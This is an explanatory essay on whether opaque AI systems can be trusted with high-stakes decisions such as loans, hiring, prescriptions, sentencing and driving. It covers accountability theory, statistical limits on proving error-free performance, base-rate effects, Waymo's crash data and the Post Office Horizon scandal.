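# Opaque AI decisions in high-stakes settings and what accountability requires

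## What does it mean to be flawless or accountable?

Companies, hospitals, courts and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to make or support decisions such as whether a lender grants a loan, which applicants an employer interviews, whether a claimant keeps a benefit, and how long a defendant spends in prison. A decision is high-stakes if it can seriously affect someone's life, health, liberty, income or legal position. Many of these AI systems are opaque, meaning that the people they affect, and sometimes the engineers who built them, cannot find out why a system gave a particular output.

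Doctors, judges and loan officers also make mistakes in high-stakes decisions. Societies let them decide anyway, partly because others can ask for their reasons and hold them accountable for their mistakes. The debate about opaque AI is about whether people can do anything comparable when a machine decides and, if not, whether a low enough error rate could make up for that.

### Dickson's argument

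In *Artificial Intelligence has to deal with its transparency problems* (The Next Web, 23 April 2017), technology writer Ben Dickson argued against leaving critical decisions to machines. He accepted that AI makes fewer mistakes than people at the tasks it masters, and he predicted that self-driving cars would eventually prevent 90 percent of road accidents. The failures he listed did little lasting damage, among them Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting racist comments within a day of its launch. But he worried about the same methods spreading into healthcare, transport and law. He concluded that to make critical decisions, "you either have to be flawless or accountable", and that AI at the time was neither.

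Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Anyone or anything that makes critical decisions can be wrong, and AI is no exception.
2. A fallible decision-maker is tolerable only if someone can give the reasons for a decision and bear responsibility for it.
3. People meet that condition. Older software met it as well, because programmers wrote its rules by hand and an investigator could trace a mistake to its source.
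4. Opaque AI does not meet it. Often its own engineers cannot explain a decision, and it is unclear who should take the blame.
5. Opaque AI should therefore not make critical decisions on its own.

Dickson was content to leave advertising, games and film suggestions to AI, since mistakes there do little harm. For critical matters, he proposed that AI handle the data-heavy research and analysis while human experts make the decision and take responsibility for the outcome. He also called on firms to make their systems easier to understand. He presented the restriction as provisional, saying that society could "not yet" trust AI with such decisions.

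A blunter version of the argument may be much older. Bonderud (2025), in *AI decision-making*, an article on IBM's website, quotes a 1979 IBM training manual as saying that a computer can never be held accountable and so must never make a management decision. The quotation's provenance is shaky. The software developer Simon Willison recounts in *A computer can never be held accountable* (2025) that someone found the page among their father's work papers, that a flood later destroyed it, and that IBM's archivists could not find another copy. Willison believes an image of the page first appeared online in February 2017, two months before Dickson wrote.

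The IBM line makes no exemption for accuracy, whereas Dickson's would let a flawless machine decide alone. That exemption is narrow, because Premise 1 needs only an error rate above zero. A system that errs once in a million cases fails the test, as does one that errs once in ten, and human experts would fail it too. Whether anyone could demonstrate a rate of zero is a separate, statistical question. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on accountability.

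### Two ways of being wrong

A system that screens for a condition, such as a tumour in a scan or a likely default on a loan, can make two kinds of error. A false positive reports the condition in a case that lacks it, and a false negative misses it in a case that has it. In a clinic, a false positive sends a healthy patient for a needless biopsy, and a false negative sends a sick patient home. In lending, a false positive denies a reliable borrower a loan, while the lender loses money on a false negative. The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system (as distinct from the developer that builds it), usually chooses the cut-off score that trades one error against the other, and the two errors do not harm it equally.

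In January 2026, Utah launched a pilot in which a chatbot from the company Doctronic handles renewals of prescriptions written by a doctor. The chatbot confirms the patient's identity, checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription and asks about medical history, according to KSL's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* An October 2026 article on the Hungarian news site Origo, *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?*, reports that the system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and that the doctors who reviewed those recommendations agreed with 91 percent of them. It held back in the other cases, for example to ask for a laboratory test, and the doctors thought it too cautious in 31 percent of these.

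That is about 65 renewals the doctors did not endorse and about 87 needless delays per 1,000 requests. If a positive result means there is a reason not to renew, the 65 are false negatives and the 87 are false positives. Both counts depend on the doctors' opinion being correct, and Origo cautions that the figures come from a limited number of cases and from reports by doctors in the programme.

### Giving reasons and bearing consequences

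Premise 2 requires someone who can explain a decision and bear responsibility for it, as if the two always came together. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), a paper about the institutions of the European Union, gives a definition that helps to separate them. It treats accountability as a relationship between an actor, the person or organisation whose conduct is in question, and a forum that can call the actor to account, such as a parliament, court, audit office or professional tribunal. The relationship counts as accountability when the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

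Bovens argued that the last element, the possibility of consequences, is essential because without it an actor is only providing information, not being held to account. The consequences need not be legal, since public embarrassment can count, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, for instance, can expose mismanagement and leave parliament to act on it. Transparency is not enough either. An agency that publishes its files makes scrutiny possible, but no particular body has to read them, ask questions or reach a verdict.

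The political scientist Lindberg, who counted well over 100 subtypes and usages of "accountability" in the literature, complained that talk of "an actor and a forum" blurs the difference between accountability and other constraints on power. The actor-and-forum definition is still useful for automated decisions, because applying it means naming who must explain a decision, to whom, and what consequences that person or body can face.

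It also separates three words that people often use as synonyms. Answerability is the part of accountability that involves giving reasons when asked. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty for it, which makes it one of the consequences an actor may face. Responsibility, as Dickson seems to have meant it, concerns who properly takes the blame. An insurer pays for a crash it did nothing to cause. A surgeon may give a full and honest account of a fatal mistake and still owe no damages, because a statute protects her or the deadline for a claim has passed.

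So an institution can explain a decision without bearing its consequences, and the reverse is also possible. In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, Johnson (2022) points to principles from the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists. One principle holds institutions responsible for what their algorithms decide, even when nobody can explain the output in detail. Another only encourages them to produce explanations. An institution that followed the first and ignored the second would bear the consequences of decisions it could not explain.

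This weakens premise 4. Dickson asked who would be responsible if a self-driving car caused a fatal accident, and observed that the passengers had no control over the car and that the manufacturer would struggle to explain what happened. The manufacturer's difficulty is a failure of answerability. Someone can still be liable, because a legislature can make the manufacturer pay whether or not anyone understands the car's software. It is harder to say whether payment is enough when no person seems to deserve the blame, a problem philosophers call the responsibility gap.

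Premise 3 also has a human exception, the jury. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman explains in *Through A Glass, Darkly* (2020) that courts value reasons because an appeal court uses the judge's reasons to look for errors in the law or in its application to the facts. A failure to give reasons can itself be a ground of appeal. Yet juries, as he notes, do not have to give reasons, even though their verdicts can send people to prison. One can reply that a jury works inside a procedure that compensates for this, with evidence in open court, directions from a judge and a right of appeal. Defenders of AI can make the same reply if they can point to a procedure of similar strength.

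Johnson argues that an algorithm could never be the actor in Bovens's sense, since it has no beliefs or obligations and cannot respond to interrogation or face consequences. On her view, the actors are the people and organisations that design and use it. Bridges are not accountable either, but when one collapses, investigators ask whether the beam that failed was flawed, whether the designers specified the wrong dimensions, whether the installers fitted it properly and whether the load exceeded what the designers expected. Some party must answer each question, and there is a professional standard for judging the answer. Johnson thinks the main gap for algorithms is the lack of such standards. Designers have no well-articulated public norms for choosing training data or for deciding when a model is accurate enough to use, and deployers adopt algorithms more or less as they see fit. If she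 is right, Dickson located the problem too much in the machine, because even with his "older software" it was the people who wrote it who were accountable.

### Written rules and trained models

The contrast between AI and older software still matters because it affects what those authors can say. A hypothetical lender's program might refuse any applicant who has missed a payment in the past year or whose repayments would exceed 40 percent of income. Somebody chose and wrote each of those conditions. A refused applicant can learn which condition applied and dispute either the fact behind it or the rule itself, and the rule's author can defend it.

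Developers of a trained model write no such conditions. They gather records of past cases with known outcomes, here perhaps 100,000 old loans, each marked "repaid" or "defaulted". They choose a general formula with adjustable numbers in it, called weights. A training procedure runs the old cases through the formula, measures how far the results fall from the recorded outcomes, shifts the weights slightly to reduce the gap, and repeats this many times. In the simplest kind of model the finished formula is a weighted sum:

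score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is a fact about the applicant, such as income or years at the same address, and each w is the weight given to that fact in training. The lender refuses anyone whose default-risk score exceeds a cut-off.

If a score is a weighted sum of five facts, a loan officer can see at a glance which of them pushed it up. A model is interpretable if it is simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation, and some learned models are. A neural network, the design behind most current AI, feeds sums like this one into further sums through many layers and transforms the result at each step, so the effect of income on the score can depend on every other fact in the application. The largest networks contain many billions of weights. Anyone who has the file can inspect every weight, but no single weight will correspond to a reason such as "missed a payment in March".

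Dickson's third premise therefore requires a distinction between systems whose calculations a person can follow and those nobody can follow. This is not the same as the distinction between rules and learning. Conventional software that many people have added to over the years can baffle almost everyone who uses it, though Chesterman holds that experts can in principle explain such a system.

### Three sources of opacity

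The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three causes of opacity in her 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"*. The first is deliberate secrecy, where a company or state agency withholds the workings of a system to protect a trade secret or to stop people from gaming it. The second is lack of technical literacy, since reading and writing code is a specialist skill that most of the people a system affects do not have. The third is the scale and complexity of the model itself. Training finds whatever combination of many thousands of features best fits the data, and that combination need not resemble any reasoning a person would use or recognise. Burrell separated these causes because they call for different remedies.

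Chesterman divides opacity in much the same way, into proprietary, complex and natural, and explains what the law can do about each. A court can order a company to disclose a secret, and it can call expert witnesses to interpret a complex system. For natural opacity, which arises from methods such as deep learning, he thinks the choice may be between finding new forms of explanation, accepting that some machine-made decisions have no explanation, and refusing to let machines make certain decisions. His example is AlphaGo, the Google program that defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its programmers could not explain how it arrived at its strategies.

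The best-known legal case about opacity concerns a secret formula. Police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, arrested Eric Loomis in 2013 over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to lesser charges of fleeing an officer and driving a stolen vehicle. Before sentencing, the court ordered an assessment from COMPAS, a program that scores defendants from one to ten on how likely they are to commit further crimes. Its developer regards the formula as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor his lawyer could see or question how the program had produced his scores. The judge cited the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record in justifying a six-year prison sentence.

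The case raises a problem for Dickson's remedy. As Dickson recommended, a human expert made the decision and used software as an advisory tool. The judge gave reasons that a higher court could review, but one of them was a number that the defendant could not test.

### Decisions now at issue

The main disputes today concern credit, hiring, welfare benefits, medical diagnosis and treatment, driving, and online platforms' deactivation of accounts, which can end a courier's or seller's income overnight. In some of these fields, the human expert in Dickson's remedy is already being phased out. EnterpriseAM's *Can AI promise Egypt's lenders more borrowers and fewer bad loans?* (2026) reported in October that Klivvr, an Egyptian financial technology firm, expects soon to let AI agents decide on loans without human approval. One attraction is cost, since paying staff to review a small loan can use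 up much of what the lender earns on it. The head of Synapse Analytics, which sells such software, told the outlet that his clients approve up to five times more customers with 40 percent fewer bad loans, but this is a vendor's claim about its own product.

Hiring shows how hard it can be to tell who decides. HireVue, whose AI conducts job interviews, told USA TODAY that a human recruiter always makes the final decision, according to Money Talks News' *It's a 'Paradox'*. But the recruiter may never see some candidates. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani and Bana (2026) analysed 4 million applications from 3 million people, all screened by one vendor's algorithms. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4 percent were recommended for rejection from all ten, more than chance would predict. The researchers concluded that people would have to apply widely to be sure that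 a human would consider their application.

### Substitutes for perfection

No deployer in these fields can offer a flawless system, so proposals for keeping AI in high-stakes decisions rely instead on explanation, records or human responsibility. If developers can give a true and usable explanation of why a system produced its output, the deployer can again answer when someone asks. Records let an outsider reconstruct what went into a decision, which version of the model ran and what the staff did with the result. Without them, a forum has little to question or judge. Human responsibility can fall on a reviewer who approves each output or on a company that the law requires to pay.

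Utah is trying versions of the last two. In October 2026, doctors still had to approve every renewal, though the company had said that summer that it expected to move soon to fully automated refills. The state office in charge told Reason that it was exploring a role for outside auditors (*Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment*, 2026). Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, speaking for himself, has asked who is liable if a refill goes wrong.

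## Can an AI system be shown to make no errors?

Dickson's exemption for a flawless machine is useful only if a developer can show that its system qualifies. Testing the system on cases with known answers cannot show this, because however many it gets right, it may fail on the next one. A test with no mistakes can only put an upper limit on the error rate.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system has the same probability p of error on every case, and that the cases are independent, so that a mistake on one makes a mistake on another neither more nor less likely. The chance of getting one case right is 1 − p, and the chance of getting n cases right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen no errors in n cases can then ask how large p could be before such a clean run became implausible. If "implausible" means a chance below 5 percent, the usual convention, the largest error rate that survives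 the test is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

If a benefits agency tries a system on 3,000 old cases and finds no mistakes, the 95 percent upper bound on its error rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1 percent. A system with that error rate would pass the same test about one time in 20, and would make about 1,000 wrong decisions in a million. The true rate may well be lower, but the agency can't tell from this test. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million correct decisions in a row, and no finite number would lower it to zero. One mistake among the 3,000 cases would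 raise the bound to about 0.16 percent.

All this assumes that the tester knows the right answers, but in the Utah prescription pilot those were only the doctors' opinions. Predictions pose a deeper problem. Two loan applicants may have identical records, yet one repays while the other loses her job and defaults. A system that has only those records must make the same prediction for both, so it will be wrong about one of them. No amount of testing can bring its error rate to zero. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a short conventional program meets its specification, but nobody can write a specification that defines which applicants will repay a loan.

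### Driverless cars

Rarer failures require longer tests. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated how much testing driverless cars would need. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and RAND put road deaths in 2013 at 32,719. Kalra and Paddock took 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as the rate to match. As *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reported, they found that driverless cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their rate was no higher. The rule of three gives the same answer, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous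 miles.

Testing for more common harms takes fewer miles. Against a human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, just under 4 million miles without an injury would be enough. But either run, if a developer achieved it, would show only that the cars were no worse than human drivers.

The website Driverless Future called RAND's conclusions untenable as stated, arguing that the statistical argument had major oversights. In December 2025 the software-reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on an engineers' mailing list, defended the conclusion as correct for anyone whose only evidence is the driving record. However, developers also have simulations, track tests and engineering analysis, which can justify more confidence than mileage alone, but only to the extent that they resemble real road conditions.

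Driverless cars have since driven much further. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, drove with nobody behind the wheel. The researchers compared Waymo's crashes with a human benchmark built from state mileage figures and police-reported crashes. According to a summary by Human Progress, Waymo had 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers in the same areas, 92 percent fewer involving pedestrians and 82 percent fewer involving cyclists. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* also reports 85 percent fewer suspected serious injuries.

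Waymo's own update of March 2026 extends the record to more than 220 million miles. EVwire reports that the company counted 707 fewer injury-causing crashes than the human benchmark predicts, a reduction of 82 percent. This implies about 155 such crashes for Waymo's cars, compared with about 860 for human drivers. A crash count does not show who was at fault, and other drivers will have caused some of the 155. Still, the record is far from showing that Waymo's cars make no errors, even though it shows fewer than human drivers would make.

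The size of the reduction is uncertain. Waymo is assessing its own product, and the March figures have not been peer reviewed. The benchmark is an estimate, because drivers do not report every crash to the police. Waymo publishes results for individual cities only where it has driven enough for a statistical comparison, so the newest cities have the least evidence. The record is also too short for a firm comparison of deaths, because at the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had only two or three fatalities over 220 million miles.

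At more than 4 million miles a week, Waymo's fleet would have passed 275 million miles during the summer of 2026. Meeting the RAND threshold also requires that those miles include no deaths, and, as Strigini pointed out, the inference assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes over those miles. Waymo has been updating its software and moving into new cities throughout.

### When most of the flags are wrong

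When a system looks for something rare, even a low error rate can make most of its accusations wrong. Suppose an agency screens 100,000 benefit claimants for fraud, and 1,000 of them (1 percent) are committing it. The system flags 95 percent of the fraudulent claimants (its sensitivity) and clears 95 percent of the honest ones (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
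| Honest | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,900 | 94,100 | 100,000 |

The vendor could truthfully advertise that the system is right about 95 percent of claimants. Yet only 950 of the 5,900 people it flags, or 16 percent, are fraudulent. There are 99 honest claimants for every fraudulent one, so the 5 percent of honest claimants it wrongly flags outnumber the 95 percent of fraudulent claimants it catches.

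An official who concludes from a "95 percent accurate" system's flag that the claimant is 95 percent likely to be guilty has therefore made a serious mistake. The specificity would have to rise to about 99 percent for even half the flags to be correct. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of the system's usefulness, since a program that cleared everyone would be right 99 percent of the time.

### Changed conditions and repeated errors

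The same system can look far better in a test than it does in use. Developers often test on a sample with many positive cases, because a few would reveal little about how well the system catches them. If half the people in the test are fraudulent, 95 percent of the flags will be correct. When the agency uses the system on a population in which 1 percent are fraudulent, that figure drops to 16 percent, even though the system's sensitivity and specificity are what the developer claimed.

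Sensitivity and specificity can shift as well. A trained model relies on patterns in its past cases, and some of those patterns are temporary. A lender's model might learn that people who have stayed at one address for ten years tend to repay. If rents rise sharply and reliable tenants start to move more often, the model will give them lower scores for moving. The lender may be slow to notice, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Applicants who discover which answers raise their scores can also change their answers accordingly. Retraining the model to address these problems produces a new system, for which the earlier test results are only indirect evidence.

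Waymo says its safety performance has held up as it expanded into airports and new cities. If so, that is good evidence that some systems cope with some changes. But the company learned this by driving in those places and counting the crashes. A test in Phoenix could not have shown that the cars would be as safe elsewhere.

The rule of three also assumes that errors are independent, which they are not when many organisations use the same model. If ten loan officers each wrongly refuse 5 percent of reliable applicants, for unrelated reasons, the chance that all ten refuse a given reliable applicant is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in 10 trillion. If the ten lenders instead use one model with the same error rate and feed it the same data, the chance is 5 percent, because anyone the model wrongly refuses is refused by every lender. Real loan officers share some prejudices and rulebooks, so their mistakes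 overlap too, though not completely. The repeated rejections that Bommasani and Bana found among job applicants came from a single vendor's algorithms.

One advantage of shared errors is that a developer can correct them everywhere at once. But someone has to find them first, and a person who has received the same answer from ten lenders has little reason to suspect it is wrong.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are especially hard to certify. They accept any text as input, so a set of test questions covers only a tiny fraction of what users will ask, and their false statements read as fluently as their true ones. The Utah doctors' disagreements with the chatbot showed that errors are not always rare. In March 2026, Baroness Levitt, a British justice minister, told the House of Lords that AI tools could not yet reliably remove identifying details from transcripts of complex and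 sensitive criminal cases (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). She said that even the location of a shop could identify a victim to local people, so trained staff had to check each transcript, which took about 45 minutes for every hour of proceedings. She gave no failure rate for the tools.

### Horizon and the presumption of reliability

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless someone produces evidence that it was not, rather than requiring proof that it makes no errors. Before 2000 the law was closer to the reverse. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, which the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) reprints in part, required anyone relying on a computer-produced document to show that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking that improper use had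 made it inaccurate. They also had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the contents.

The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, began consulting on section 69 in 1995, according to Computer Weekly. By 1997 the Commission had decided that the section served no useful purpose. Parliament repealed it in 1999, and the courts relied instead on a common-law presumption that "mechanical instruments were in order at the material time". In *Evidence from computers*, the barrister Stephen Mason notes that the Commission took "mechanical instruments" to include computers.

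In principle, a defendant can easily rebut the presumption. Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* describes the threshold as low, and once a defendant meets it, the prosecution must prove the evidence reliable to the criminal standard. But Mason argues that in practice the presumption reversed the burden of proof. Showing that a program has a bug generally requires access to the program, or at least to its error records, and the defendant has neither.

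In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in its branches. It held subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran many of those branches, responsible for any money that Horizon showed as missing. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015, based on Horizon's figures. In December 2019 a High Court judge found that faults in Horizon could make it show shortfalls that did not exist. Parliament passed legislation in May 2024 to overturn about 900 convictions.

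The base-rate problem helps to explain how a system that mostly works could contribute to so many wrongful convictions. Suppose, with invented figures, that of 10,000 people running branches, 50 are stealing, and that the software creates a false shortfall for one in 200 of the others, also about 50. The software is right at more than 99 percent of branches. But prosecutors look only at branches with unexplained shortfalls, and about half of those are run by honest people. A presumption based on how computers usually behave is therefore weakest in the cases that come to court.

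How much the presumption itself was to blame is open to dispute. The member who proposed one amendment to overturn it said it had contributed to miscarriages of justice, including the Horizon cases (Post Office Scandal, *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*). The government blamed the convictions on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and pointed out that no change to the presumption would stop a party from misleading a court (Ministry of Justice, *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, 2025). Both explanations could be true, because the presumption could persuade a defence lawyer that challenging Horizon's figures was pointless, but the failure to disclose looks like the larger cause.

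Horizon was conventional software with human-written rules, and its failure did not depend on machine learning. Experts who gained access to its records could identify the faults, but for years no independent investigator had the chance to do so. This is a problem for Dickson's third premise, that older software was accountable because an investigator could trace a mistake to its source.

Changing the law has been slow. The Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on the presumption in January 2025 and closed it that April. Restoring section 69 as it stood would create problems, since its wording could now cover every text message and email in a criminal trial. The ministry therefore suggested limiting any reform to evidence generated by software, including AI, and excluding material that a device merely records. Probable Futures, an academic project, replied that both section 69 and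 the presumption that followed it were outdated.

In February 2026 the Labour peer Baroness Chakrabarti proposed restoring section 69 anyway, through an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill. She withdrew it after a debate in which, by her account, nobody properly opposed the idea (Parallel Parliament). In March she returned with a more flexible version. It would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if the court thought that nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, said a meeting with Levitt had left him believing that she wanted to act through court rules instead. He also cited a letter from her showing that France, Germany and India all require more proof of digital evidence than England does, and observed that their criminal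 courts still functioned (Parallel Parliament). Baroness Kidron called the court-rules route a "quick fix" and asked how a person without proper access to the system could make a case against it (Parallel Parliament). Chakrabarti withdrew the second amendment too.

The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record that members discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof, in every case with computer output, that the computer had worked correctly. They approved draft rules on hearsay and direct evidence from computer systems, for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate. The Bill has since become the Victims and Courts Act 2026. The Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), most of which took effect on 5 October, list no change on computer evidence, so the presumption appears to be still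 in force. Computer Weekly's *Post Office chair defends 'inappropriate and harmful' position on Capture appeals* reported in May that the Post Office is contesting three appeals against convictions that relied on software older than Horizon. Its chairman told MPs in January that legislation should overturn such convictions all at once, but he maintains that until then the Post Office must follow the ordinary rules on appeals.

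### Better than the alternative

It seems perverse to demand perfection of machines when the people they would replace make so many mistakes. Human drivers in the United States were involved in 2.3 million reported injuries in 2013. A regulator who banned driverless cars until someone proved that they never crash would be choosing those injuries over a smaller number. On this view, the fair standard is whether a system does better than whatever would otherwise make the decision.

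This seems right as an objection to the "flawless" half of Dickson's argument. Nobody can meet a standard of zero errors, and Dickson himself expected driverless cars to prevent most accidents. Evidence can also address the comparative standard, as Waymo's record shows. A fair comparison can settle whether a hospital, lender or transport authority should expect fewer mistakes overall from the machine. To be fair, the comparison must cover similar cases for the machine and the people, and it must count both kinds of error. The Egyptian vendor's claim of 40 percent fewer bad loans, for example, covers the mistakes that cost lenders money but omits the reliable borrowers whom the software turned away. The choice of human also matters. The average for drivers includes drunk ones, so a car that is safer than average may not be safer than a sober, experienced driver.

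Even a fair comparison concerns totals, and totals can improve while some people do worse. Suppose that caseworkers wrongly refuse 8,000 of 100,000 claimants and a new system wrongly refuses 5,000. If the caseworkers would have treated 2,000 of those 5,000 correctly, the change spares 5,000 people a wrongful refusal and imposes one on 2,000 others, for a net gain of 3,000. The agency may be justified in making that trade, but it still owes the 2,000 more than a statement that the average has improved. Whether it owes them reasons, a rehearing or money is a question about accountability that can't be settled by measuring error rates. Strigini makes the related point that early users of a new technology may bear risks from which later users benefit.

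A good average also does not establish that a particular decision was right. A subpostmaster on trial for theft needed to know whether Horizon had recorded her own branch's accounts correctly. She could not have learned this from proof that Horizon was more reliable than a human bookkeeper. She needed the underlying records, which the Post Office and Fujitsu controlled.

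## If a system is usually right, why does opacity matter?

If a developer has shown, as far as tests can, that its system makes fewer mistakes than the people it would replace, some philosophers think that nearly settles whether to use it. In their view, a hospital that rejects such a system because nobody can explain it puts the doctor's wish to understand ahead of the patient's health.

### London's argument from medicine

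The philosopher Alex John London made an influential case for this view in 2019, pointing out that doctors often cannot explain why their treatments work. They prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone understood how it relieved pain, and psychiatrists still do not fully know why lithium stabilizes mood. A structural engineer can explain why a bridge will stand, because the physics of loads and materials is well understood. London thinks critics of opaque AI expect medicine to be like engineering, even though medical theories of cause and effect are patchy and often less trustworthy than the results of a good trial.

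Trusting medical theories has sometimes harmed patients. Surgeons long favoured radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop the disease from returning. They could have clearly explained this reasoning to any patient, but clinical trials eventually showed that it was wrong.

London's argument can be set out in four steps:

1. A hospital should use whatever method does best for its patients.
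2. Where knowledge of causes is incomplete, careful testing is better evidence of what does best than an explanation is.
3. An opaque system sometimes does better in tests than any system a person can follow.
4. In those cases, a hospital that insists on the explainable system will miss more diagnoses or order more needless tests.

If an opaque system catches 92 of every 100 cancers and an interpretable one catches 88, with equal numbers of false alarms, choosing the interpretable system means missing four more cancers in every 100. In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) quotes London's conclusion that putting explanation first is "unwarranted in domains where our knowledge of underlying causal systems is lacking".

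Premise 3 is true of some tasks, but not in general. Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear inverse relation between a model's accuracy and how easy it is to explain. A hospital should therefore find out whether an interpretable model would do as well before it accepts an opaque one.

The comparison with drugs is also incomplete. A psychiatrist may not know how lithium works, but she knows that she prescribed it to this patient because he has bipolar disorder and trials show that lithium helps people who have it. Another psychiatrist can check the diagnosis. An opaque diagnostic system hides the reasons that connect the patient to the decision. London answers that doctors' judgement is often opaque in the same way. An experienced doctor adjusts a treatment for a patient's age and other illnesses without being able to say exactly how, and an equally good colleague might adjust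 it differently.

London wants regulators to approve each system for specific tasks, much as they approve drugs for specific conditions, after trials against current care and with regular checks afterwards. But it is hard to know which task a system has learned. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described how a model trained on hospital records could learn that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. But a hospital that used the model's scores to decide whom to send home would have put asthmatic patients in danger.

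London thinks the case shows that hospitals need to test a system for the exact use they have in mind. The model could predict who would die under existing care, but nobody should have expected it to predict who would die without that care. London is right, but someone first has to notice the difference. A doctor reading an interpretable model can see that asthma lowers the risk score and object before the hospital sends any asthmatic patients home. With an opaque model, the hospital might learn of the problem only from a trial in which it sent those patients home.

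### Trusting a reliable process

London's argument is about what hospitals should do, but Durán and Jongsma (2021) reached a similar position from the theory of knowledge. They drew on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer cannot say how the process works. People rely on their memories, for example, without knowing any neuroscience. As Buijsman recounts, Durán and Jongsma argued that a doctor may likewise trust the chemotherapy dose an AI system recommends, provided the system is reliable. They accepted that the system remains opaque but denied that this was a reason to distrust it.

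To count as reliable in their sense, a system must do well in tests, its developers must specify, code and maintain it properly, and its outputs must make sense given what experts know. A program that scores people's criminality from photographs of their faces would not qualify even if it did well in a test, since experts have no reason to think facial structure indicates criminality.

One problem is that a system's reliability is measured over a range of cases, and it may be much less reliable for patients like the one being treated. Suppose a system is right for 98 percent of the nine-tenths of patients who resemble its training cases but only 68 percent of the rest, which makes it right for 95 percent overall. A doctor who knows only the overall figure will trust the system far too much with patients from the smaller group. Testers can measure accuracy separately for groups they have thought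 of, such as women or people over 80. Krishnan (2020), another critic of demands for explanation, relies on this kind of check when she argues that developers can find discrimination by comparing outcomes, without understanding the model. The check works less well if the smaller group is one that nobody has thought to look for, such as patients whose scans came from one brand of machine.

Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, compares trust in opaque AI to the more familiar trust people place in human experts. People evacuate their homes when a meteorologist tells them to, and they live near nuclear power stations that they cannot assess. A patient would need something like a specialist's training to follow the specialist's reasoning fully. Ross thinks people demand transparency mostly to establish that a process deserves trust, so if they can establish this in another way, they may be entitled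 to use an opaque system.

Patients rely on specialists whose reasoning they cannot follow, but other specialists can follow it. They test her competence, review her work and testify against her if she is negligent, and the patient's trust rests partly on this scrutiny. There may be nobody who can scrutinize the most complex models in this way, because additional training would not enable anyone to follow their calculations. Trust in those models would then have to rest on test results alone.

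### The charge of a double standard

Zerilli and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that people demand more of machines because they overestimate how well they understand one another. They review evidence that human decisions also have serious transparency problems. People act on hunches, and they can sincerely give reasons that had nothing to do with why they decided as they did. If societies accept this in judges and loan officers, and AI is little worse, a stricter rule for AI is a double standard. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, reported a similar argument from a team of researchers, who warned that demanding more transparency from an accurate algorithm than from a less accurate person might harm social welfare. The magazine added that this argument depends on the algorithm being more accurate, and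 that anyone making it should supply clear evidence of that.

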